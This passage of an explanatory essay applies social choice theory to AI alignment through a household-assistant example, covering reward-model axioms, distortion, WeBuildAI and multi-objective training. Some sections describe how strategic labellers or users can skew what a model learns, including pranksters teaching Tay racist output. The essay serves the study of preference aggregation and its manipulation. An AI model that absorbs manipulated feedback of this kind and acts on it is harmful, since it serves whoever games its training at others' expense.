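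Finally, the assistant can collect more information than rankings. If utilities can be compared between people, adding them up satisfies the counterparts of all five conditions. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's utilities more precisely does not help if nothing connects one person's scale to another's. To avoid Arrow's problem this way, the assistant must therefore have a way to compare Ana's 10 with Cleo's 1. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same total does not avoid Arrow's problem, because adding an option changes the totals and can reverse how the group ranks two other options.

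### When a reward model overrules everyone

The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that AI developers should use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it. One benefit is that developers can test existing training methods against the theory's conditions.

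Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models on two of them. Unanimity is familiar from Arrow. The other, pairwise majority consistency, requires the model to reproduce the majority's preference on every pair of options whenever some ranking that the model can represent does so. They studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of features and add the features up with learned weights. Training minimises a loss ℓ, which depends on how far the model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. Ge and colleagues proved that training fails both conditions for some set of people and responses if

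- ℓ is somewhere lower than ℓ(0), and
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The standard loss, log(1 + eˣ), meets these requirements.

The failure of unanimity is surprising, since ordinary voting rules all satisfy it. A version of their counterexample shows how it happens. Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth. A majority of users like both equally, and the rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

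| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks A over B over C, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The model that best fits these comparisons scores responses only on detail, so it puts the three in the majority's order, with equal gaps between them. A fourth response, D, has slightly less detail than C and is warmer by twice as much. Both groups prefer D to C, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it has less detail. But the model still scores D below C. The two responses are so similar that misordering them adds very little to the loss, compared with the large differences between A, B and C.

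A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of any fixed width of at least two with suitable limits on its parameters. For linear models, the paper restores unanimity by changing the data so that comparisons point equally in all directions and the compared responses are always equally far apart, but majority consistency can still fail.

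Changing the training method also helps. Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violated the conditions less often than the standard linear model on artificial and real data. The algorithm still needs a more efficient approximation when there are many options.

These theorems prove that failures exist but don't show how often they happen. Hollender and Kraiczy note that large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Unanimity is more common in a family of three, where the assistant can ask before acting whether everyone prefers something else.

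### What comparisons cannot reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much utility people could lose because comparisons leave out how much they care. They define a training method's *distortion* as

best achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the method

for the worst possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method could lose half of the achievable utility.

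In this model, utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person's choices follow the formula that the usual reward model assumes, but with the person's utilities multiplied by a number β in place of the scores. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the option they value more. At β = 5, they choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and an option that is 0.1 better about 62% of the time.

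Small preferences count for too much, because a gap of 0.1 has much more than a tenth of the effect of a gap of 1. If showing the Pell Grant information is better by 1 for a fifth of students and worse by 0.1 for the rest, it is preferred in only about 50% of comparisons, the same as if nobody cared either way.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

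(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a model so that no alternative way of responding would win more than half of the comparisons against it, which amounts to a maximal lottery. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, or roughly twice the limit. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original one. Under that restriction, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and some ways of selecting pairs for comparison remove any upper bound that depends only on β.

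These are worst cases, and average utility is not the only consideration. If Ana, Ben and Cleo always choose the option they prefer, Nash learning selects the lake every time. The product would protect Cleo better, but Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot support such a rule. The data would look the same whether everyone was indifferent or two equal camps held strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart.

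A household assistant is in a much better position, because it can ask Cleo dozens of questions and knows that the answers are hers. It still can't tell from those answers how her points compare with Ana's. Gölz and colleagues' model makes them comparable by assuming that β is the same for everyone. If Ana's answers vary while Cleo always answers the same way, an assistant using this model would conclude that Cleo cares more, although she may just be more decisive.

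### Protecting minorities

Ordinary training may follow a majority's preferences and ignore a minority's, according to an argument by Chakraborty and colleagues that Gölz and colleagues cite. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed *max-min training*, which applies the lowest-utility rule to groups. It sorts the people who gave feedback into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and then trains the assistant to maximise

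min over groups g of the average of r_g(response)

where r_g is group g's reward model. If the household's three members were the groups and the rewards matched their utilities, the method would choose the museum. But comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged, yet could change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore need some other way to put the groups on a common scale.

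An assistant can sometimes give different responses to groups that want different things. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's responses to the groups a user belongs to, such as older users or people who write code. With enough data, it guarantees every group the same limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees for the population as a whole, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the worst-off group lost about 7% of its achievable utility instead of 22%.

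People who want different outings can't all get their way on a single shared one, but over many outings each of them can get their way some of the time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that a community uses repeatedly to rank options by weighted features, where each voter has preferred weights. The goal is for a group that makes up 40% of the voters to agree with at least 40% of the pairwise rankings over time. Averaging everyone's weights can fall far short of this. If 60% of voters want exactly the opposite of what the other 40% want, the averaged weights produce the same rankings as the majority's, and the minority disagrees with every ranking.

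Their alternative, the *angular mean*, treats each voter's weights as a direction and chooses the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. In this example, the chosen direction is 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If options are equally likely to differ in any direction, two directions produce the same ranking for a share of option pairs equal to 1 − angle/180°, so the majority agrees with 60% of the rankings and the minority with 40%. Baharav and colleagues proved that, under this condition, every group agrees with at least its proportional share of the angular mean's rankings.

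The shares are fair, but in such an extreme case the method reaches them in an odd way. To move away from the majority's preferences without adopting the minority's, it has to give weight to features that neither group cares about, so irrelevant details in effect determine whose turn it is. An explicit rota would do the same thing more openly.

### WeBuildAI

The most complete attempt to put aggregation into practice is *WeBuildAI*, for which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Dispatchers decided which organisation received each donation, sometimes more than 100 a day, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to places with greater need could mean longer drives, so the charity wanted an algorithm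 that balanced the interests of everyone involved.

The researchers recruited donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the charity's staff, and built 23 models of individual judgement. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of hypothetical recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and several other factors. From these choices, the researchers learned how much weight the person gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then compared these with the learned model without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched people's answers about 83% of the time on average, and the hand-written rules about 78%.

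For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought that some roles should have more influence than others. On average, they wanted to give 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each had about five times as many votes as each recipient organisation. The software showed a dispatcher the top twelve recipients and how each role had ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final decision.

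Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Human dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poorer areas, with slightly shorter trips. But this was a simulation that applied only some of the practical constraints dispatchers had faced. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so the algorithm's improvement in equality is impressive mainly because it didn't require longer trips.

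The participants trusted the algorithm more because they had helped to build it. The staff also learned that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mainly about short drives. But nearly all the participants were white, and staff at the recipient organisations took part in place of the people who would eat the food.

The study is also weak evidence about serious conflict. Baharav and colleagues analysed preferences from this project and two others, and found that people's weights were fairly similar and that every aggregation rule they tried gave each group its proportional share. The rules produced clearly different results only after the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. So although WeBuildAI shows that ordinary people can build models of their own judgement and accept a vote among them, it doesn't show that the Borda count would satisfy someone in Cleo's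 position. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for governing AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but nobody has yet implemented it there.

### Preferences that may not deserve their weight

Every rule so far takes people's preferences as given. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that combined preferences may not match what is good for people or what is morally acceptable. It also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number leaves these out. Some values, it adds, may not be comparable even within one person.

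WeBuildAI gives an example of constructed preferences. When one staff member wrote scoring rules, she favoured poorer areas. When she compared particular recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, but a researcher who had used only the scoring rules would have recorded different preferences.

Defenders of aggregation can reply that the rules don't have to use raw preferences. Cleo may rate the lake at 1 because she wrongly believes it has no shade, in which case the assistant should correct her before adding up the scores. Harsanyi wanted to count the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, and to exclude malice and envy. Suppose two of Ana's ten points for the lake come from the pleasure of watching Cleo suffer there. Without them, the lake's total falls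 to 18 and the beach wins with 19. This answers the objection in principle, but somebody must still decide which preferences to correct or leave out, and an assistant that corrects people's preferences too freely will end up acting on its own preferences instead of theirs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms that suit their roles and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. This may well work better than combining preferences for questions of privacy or authority. But a household that agrees on every norm may still have to choose between visiting a lake and visiting a museum. Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose one action.

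When a person cannot compare some values, the assistant can sometimes still combine preferences by using ranges of ratings. If Ben can't say how the museum compares with the other outings and his rating could be anything from 4 to 8, the museum's total is between 14 and 18, so the lake still has the highest total. If instead his rating of the lake could be anything from 6 to 9, the lake's total is between 17 and 20 and the beach's is 19, so the assistant can't tell which is higher until Ben says more.

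## What happens when the parties misstate what they want?

Ana, Ben and Cleo's assistant adds up the ratings they give it but cannot check them. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 10. If everyone is honest, the lake wins with a total of 20. But Cleo can report 0 for the lake, 0 for the beach and 10 for the museum.

| Outing | Ana | Ben | Cleo's report | Reported total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
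| Lake | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Beach | 9 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Museum | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** | 15 |

The museum now wins by 20 to 19. Cleo's true utility rises from 1 to 5, while the true total falls from 20 to 15. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person may prefer this result, but the household chose a rule meant to maximise the total.

Cleo's lie works only because Ana and Ben honestly gave the museum a 5. If they also exaggerate, giving the lake 10 and everything else 0, the lake wins by 20 to 10 and Cleo gains nothing by lying. The assistant then knows only each person's favourite, so it can't find a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

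Other ways of combining ratings have the same weakness. If everyone is honest, choosing the outing with the highest minimum rating protects Cleo by selecting the museum. But if Ana reports 0 for both the beach and the museum, the lake wins because its minimum is Cleo's 1, and Ana's utility rises from 5 to 10. Giving each person the same number of points to divide between the outings doesn't help either. If everyone divides their points in proportion to their true utilities, the beach wins, but Cleo can make the museum win by putting all her points on it.

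### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any rule avoids this problem. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. The theorem covers rules that meet these conditions:

- The rule takes a ranking from each person and always selects exactly one option, without using chance.
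- People may submit any ranking.
- At least three options can win, each under some combination of rankings.

The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

If Ana's and Ben's reports stay fixed, Cleo can bring about any of the three outings by varying hers under the sum of ratings. She gets the lake by being honest, the beach by giving it 10 and the others 0, and the museum by the lie in the table. A strategyproof rule would always give her the best outing she could get by any report when she tells the truth. It would have to do the same for Ana and Ben, whose options depend on what she reports. With three or more possible results and no limits on people's rankings, only a dictatorship can do this for everyone.

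The conditions suggest some ways to remove the incentive to lie. If only the lake and the museum are available, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. But someone must first rule out the beach. If the household's preferences always fit a line from lake to beach to museum, the assistant can ask for each person's favourite and choose the middle one. The answers are lake, lake and museum, so it chooses the lake. Cleo can't change that by lying, but she doesn't get the museum either.

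Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that rules involving chance fall outside the theorem and may be strategyproof. The simplest is a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person's name and follows that person's wishes. The household would go to the lake two times in three, to the museum one time in three, and never to the beach. The average total would be 18.3, compared with 20 for the lake and 18 for choosing an outing blindly. A fixed rota also removes the reason to lie about any one week, since one person decides for that week.

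### Learning from what people do

People can also mislead an assistant that watches their behaviour instead of asking what they want. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the result, whether those actions are ballots, ratings or other behaviour. Unless there is a dictator or only two results are possible, somebody's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do. For example, if the assistant infers tastes from browsing history, Cleo can open pages about museums to sway the result.

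Fickinger and colleagues studied this in their 2020 work on multi-principal assistance games. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot works for one person without knowing that person's reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to them. It learns by watching. The person wants the robot to succeed, so they have every reason to teach it well. With several people, the robot maximises a combination of their rewards, such as the sum, but each person still wants to maximise their own. Someone who demonstrates a task and then lives with the robot's choices receives

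α × (value of the demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot does)

where α (alpha) is the weight of the demonstration, and both values use the person's true reward function. If α is small enough, a demonstration is in effect a free ballot, and Gibbard's theorem applies.

A common learning method is especially easy to exploit. It pools everyone's demonstrations and finds rewards that would make the robot's behaviour match their average. Suppose Ana prefers to spend 50% of her free time outdoors and Cleo prefers 30%. If both are honest, the robot aims for 40%. But Cleo can spend only 10% of her time outdoors while the robot is watching, which brings the average down to the 30% she wants. Ana can respond by spending 90% outdoors, and they will soon be at opposite extremes.

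Fickinger and colleagues simulated such an attack on a small grid, where two people walked routes and a robot learned from both. When the two wanted similar things, the second person did best by walking honestly. When the first person cared only about something the second didn't care about, the second did better with a misleading route. In a December 2020 version, they showed that a computer can find the best misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

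### When lying has a price

People who fake a demonstration can end up with less of what they want. In the "bandit" variant of the game, named after slot machines, people choose among options and immediately receive whatever their choice is worth to them. The robot sees the choice but not its value.

Suppose each member of the household first takes six outings alone. The assistant treats each person's most frequent destination as a vote, then chooses one outing for everyone. Cleo loses at least 2 points each day she goes somewhere other than the museum, because the museum is worth 5 to her and her second choice, the beach, is worth 3. She would have to go elsewhere on at least three days to hide her favourite, losing at least 6 points. The shared outing is worth at most 5 to her, so she cannot gain overall by hiding her preference.

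Fickinger and colleagues proved a general version. Let R be the value of a person's favourite, Δ (delta) its lead over the next best option, and γ (gamma) any share between 0 and 1. If the number of trials exceeds R / ((1 − γ)Δ), anyone who chooses their favourite less than a share γ of the time does worse than if they had been honest. For Cleo and a share of one half, that means more than five trials. This assumes the assistant acts only once afterwards. If it used what it learned for fifty weekends, the same argument would require more than 250 trials.

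The December version calls a system "collegial" if people get enough of the total reward through their own actions. For whole-number rewards of up to 10, honesty is guaranteed to be best if a person's own demonstration counts more than ten times as much as the robot's action. This condition is awkward because people usually want an assistant so that they can do less themselves.

Smaller consequences for the person who lies also encourage honesty. Suppose three people vote on three outings, a random draw breaks ties, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If one of the others votes for Cleo's second choice and the other for her third, an honest vote from her produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, so she gains by lying if its utility, b, is above 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that this is true of a third of possible preferences.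 If she must also take the outing she votes for, and it counts as much as the shared one, she gains by lying only when 2b > a + 1/3, where a is the utility of her favourite. The share then falls to a ninth. In the grid simulation, honesty became the best strategy once the weight on the demonstration passed about 100, and the robot's behaviour then served the two people much better overall. That threshold depends on the simulation's units, so demonstrations don't always have to matter a hundred times as much.

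Even honest demonstrations can reveal too little. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person will choose it. Fickinger and colleagues designed a procedure that makes people reveal their full rankings. In each round, everyone picks an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person has not picked it before. An option earns 1 point when it is someone's first pick, 1/2 when it is their second, and so on. After each round, the robot may stop early and choose an option blindly, which happens half the time overall. Otherwise, it draws an option at the end with probability proportional to its points.

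The best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this procedure achieves on average, where M is the number of options. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it would select the lake about 38% of the time, the museum 32% and the beach 30%. The household would get honest rankings, but using them this way would raise the average total only to 18.1, from the 18 it would get by choosing at random.

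### Strategic labellers

The people who compare responses to train a chatbot may also care how it behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes them as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. In the example with five people, the beach beat the lake under the Borda count, which the usual reward model follows. If two of the three people who prefer the lake falsely rank the museum above the beach, the lake wins.

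In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed labellers who each want the trained model to serve their own interests. They proved that two existing methods for combining diverse feedback are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, reduce average welfare almost to zero even when a good alternative exists. The labeller does this by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, which pulls the model away from what the others want.

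They also proved that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies Gibbard's results. For example, if one labeller's preferences decide the outcome, the chosen response might be worth 1 to that labeller and 0 to everyone else, even though another response would have been worth nearly 1 to everyone. With a hundred labellers, the chosen response would then provide about 1% of the achievable welfare.

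Stronger assumptions allow a better result. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently. Their method estimates each person's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. For example, if three people's weights on brevity are 2, 3 and 4, and the third person reports 40 instead of 4, the average rises from 3 to 15 but the median stays at 3.

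The limit on what anyone can gain by lying then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour well. Four times as many comparisons halve it. Part of the limit on lost welfare shrinks only as more people take part, so the guarantee suits a company with thousands of labellers better than a family of three. The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, because a response can hardly be both very brief and very detailed. Using the middle weight protects the group from a liar by disregarding how much people care, so it also disregards how much somebody cares when their weight really is 40.

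*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted-sum assumption but considers a model that faces many separate choices between two responses. The model can settle each choice by a vote in which extra support for a response never reduces its chance of winning. This is strategyproof because every vote has only two options and each person's utility adds up across choices. Random dictatorship is one such voting rule, and a single model that answers partly at random can match its effect on everyone's welfare, either exactly or as closely as desired.

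Ordinary preference training is closely related. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a model faces the same choices in use as in training, it has the same effect on welfare as answering each question by copying a randomly chosen labeller. When labellers always choose what they prefer, nobody gains by lying. This result applies to a model that follows its learned probabilities rather than one that always picks the highest-scoring response, so it does not contradict the earlier results.

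Getting the parties to state their preferences honestly still means losing some welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real human choices to calculate how much less welfare an equal-chance random dictatorship would produce than maximising the total.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
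| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses are larger where majorities are narrower. They are shares of the improvement over tossing a coin, a stricter measure than shares of total utility. By a similar measure, the household does much worse. Choosing blindly gives 18 and the lake gives 20, so a random dictatorship's 18.3 achieves only a sixth of the possible improvement. In theory the loss has no upper limit, because a random dictatorship will usually follow a large majority with a weak preference even if a few people intensely prefer the opposite.

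### Payments, limits and repeated dealings

Payments can make people cover the losses they cause others by changing a decision. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the amount by which their participation lowers the total value the others report. Suppose a point is worth a dollar. Without Cleo, Ana and Ben would go to the lake and get a total of 19 points. Her lie sends them to the museum, where they get 10, so she pays $9 for an outing worth only $4 more to her, whereas she would pay nothing if she were honest.

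Honest people may have to pay too. Without Ben, the beach would win and give Ana and Cleo 12 points together. They get only 11 at the lake, so Ben owes $1. The money must leave the household, because if Ana received part of it, she would have a reason to inflate Cleo's bill. A dollar may also be worth much more to one person than to another.

For AI training, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies such payments for people who compare ways of dividing resources instead of giving exact numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists older schemes that pay for truthful opinions when nobody can check them immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Most families, for example, would probably not agree to be billed by their assistant.

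A developer can instead limit each person's influence. One of Wojtowicz and colleagues' constraints caps how far the result may fall below a reference for everyone except a given person. If the lake is the reference and Ana and Ben may together lose at most 5 points, Cleo can no longer get the museum, because they would lose 9. She can still get the beach by exaggerating her rating of it, because they would lose only 3. The cap would also block the museum if she had an excellent reason to avoid both the lake and the beach. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum, by contrast, gives extra influence to whoever would fall below it, which rewards people for claiming to be badly off. Under the rule "never choose an outing that anyone rates below 3", Cleo can get the museum by lowering her rating of the beach by just one point.

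A system that people use repeatedly can give more influence to those who have proved reliable. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers paid workers who rate responses over many rounds. The goal is to weight the workers so that honest ones gain more long-term influence or payment than dishonest ones, and the average loss per round eventually vanishes. A household assistant has no correct answer to check Cleo's rating of the lake against, but it can compare her ratings with what she does on her own weekends, and Ana and Ben will notice if she enjoys every trip she rated 0. Repetition also makes a successful lie more valuable, though, if the assistant remembers it for months.

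### Do people really do this?

People change their behaviour to influence what software learns about them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 participants use a music player. Participants told that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adjusting their behaviour in similar ways in everyday life, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. These users were trying to get better recommendations for themselves, and nobody else's interests were at stake.

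The early chatbot Tay is a closer example of a conflict between users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to users exaggerating because they wanted offensive entertainment. They argue that it would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences.

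Other experiments show people changing their usual behaviour without an obvious selfish motive. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. When participants knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals, they answered differently to teach it fairness, even if they would never benefit. The change persisted in a later session in which their answers no longer trained an AI.

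This may not have been a deliberate strategy. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested whether it was in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, where participants could earn the most by accepting unfair offers. Participants tended to reject those offers, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said the earlier participants "could just be taking the easy way out". An assistant that learned from such behaviour would still get a distorted picture of what people normally choose.

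There is also some evidence that people act selfishly towards machines. *The art of compensation* cites an experiment in which people cheated more against machines than against people, and a review of more than 90 studies which found that people try to exploit artificial players. These findings may not apply to Cleo, because her lie would disadvantage Ana and Ben, whom she has to live with. A direct test would be to give real groups a shared assistant, tell them how it combines their ratings, and compare those ratings with what each person chooses when nobody else is affected.

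## Can the assistant learn the trade-offs between the parties?

The assistant could learn from honest ratings what each outing is worth to Ana, Ben and Cleo, but not how much each person should count. A developer might hope the assistant could learn this from data too, as it learned to translate or write code.

The assistant can learn how well each action serves each person from what people say and do. It can then find the Pareto-optimal compromises without any more information about the people, although the search is hard when the options are all the texts a model could write. To choose among these compromises, it needs a weight for each person's interests. For the household, the choice between the lake, the beach and the museum depends on Cleo's weight, which the ratings don't determine.

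### Training a model at several weights

Most work on trade-offs in language models is about qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and brevity, and not about people. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies combine the rewards for different qualities into a single number. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

total reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × brevity

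Here w is a number from 0 to 1. A developer who trains a model at each of several values of w gets a family of models, from terse to thorough, and can let users choose among them.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied a method of this kind called MODPO. It learns from pairs of responses. For each pair, training in effect aims for

β × d = w × h + (1 − w) × m

where h is the first response's lead in helpfulness, m is its lead in the other quality, and d is how far training has shifted the model towards the first response and away from the second. The number β (beta) controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the first response leads by 2 points on helpfulness but trails by 3 on brevity. At w = 0.8 the right-hand side is 1, so the model learns to favour the first response. At w = 0.5 it is −0.5, so the model learns to favour the second.

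Each weight needs its own training run, so Tsoi and Dönmez tested two shortcuts for weights that had no trained model: using the model trained at the nearest weight, and blending the parameters of the two nearest models. They traded off helpfulness against harmlessness and compared each shortcut with a model trained directly at the desired weight. Blending had about half the average error of the nearest model on harmlessness (1.18 points versus 2.32) and about the same error on helpfulness. Neither shortcut reliably matched direct training.

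Equal changes in a person's weight may not produce equal changes in the assistant's behaviour. Suppose Cleo's weight can range from 0 to 10 and the others keep a weight of 1. The assistant chooses the museum at any weight above 3, which is 70% of the range, and the beach only between 1.5 and 3, which is 15%. *SURF* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing weights that spread the resulting compromises evenly.

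### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Some Pareto-optimal choices don't win under any weighted sum. Suppose the household could also visit a zoo, worth 6 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. The zoo is Pareto-optimal, because Cleo prefers it to the lake and the beach, and Ana and Ben prefer it to the museum. But a coin toss between the beach and the museum is worth an average of 7 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. So if Ana has any weight, the average of the weighted totals for the beach and the museum is higher than the zoo's total, and at least one of them must beat the zoo.

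*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes the same limitation in language models. The Pareto-optimal results form a boundary called the Pareto front, and a weighted sum can miss large parts of it where the boundary curves inwards. The Tchebyshev rule can reach them. It measures how far each option falls short of the best that each person could get, multiplies each shortfall by that person's weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 3 for Cleo and 1 for the others, it picks the zoo:

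| Outing | Ana's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Cleo's shortfall × 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Beach | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Zoo | 4 | 3 | 3 | **4** |
| Museum | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The household may not lose much by missing the zoo. If it goes out often, it can alternate between the beach and the museum, which is better for Ana than the zoo and no worse for the others. Missing such an option matters more for a decision that people make once and don't want to leave to chance, such as which flat to rent.

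Alternatives to the weighted sum also have practical drawbacks. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored several that could in theory reach the missing compromises. One had to rely on the results of individual attempts, which varied too much for the training method's usual safeguard to control. *One Model for All* (2026) describes algorithms that trace the whole front as too computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters, and proposes a single controllable model instead.

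Training on a weighted sum can also make one goal worse when it could have improved both. Suppose one small change to the model raises the quality of summaries by 4 and lowers their brevity by 1, while another raises brevity by 1 and leaves quality alone. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, the first change improves the total by 3 and the second by 0.2. Standard training moves in proportion to these gains, so it makes fifteen units of the first change for every unit of the second, and brevity falls by 14. One unit of the first change and two of the second would have improved both quality and brevity.

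In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the weighted step and add a correction that helps whichever objective would otherwise improve least. The correction sometimes favoured the objective the user cared about less too much, so they capped each objective's share of it at that objective's weight. They tested the method on 92,858 pairs of summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. When the weights were unequal, two older methods generally improved one quality but worsened the other, while the new method improved both. In a separate safety test, a judge model chose the new method's answers in most comparisons, though not in every setting.

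The user still had to supply the weights. These methods help a developer find good compromises and reach a chosen one, but they don't show which one to choose.

### When is a dial worth having?

Some objectives hardly conflict, so one model can serve both. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict this before training, using two measurements. The conflict rate is how often two qualities favour different responses in the training pairs. The correlation shows whether the starting model's responses that score well on one quality also score well on the other. They paired helpfulness with several other qualities that human labellers had rated:

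| Quality paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Brevity | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |

For correctness and coherence, they argue, a dial would offer "a false choice", because a single well-trained model can improve on both.

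The measurements failed on a second dataset, which GPT-4 had labelled. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each had a correlation with helpfulness above 0.8, yet training made each one worse at every weight. The trained models had started to write very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, scores on both qualities rose, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the models generated text. They used small models, trained each one only once and scored the responses with reward models, so the table is useful for deciding what to check, but its values are not constants.

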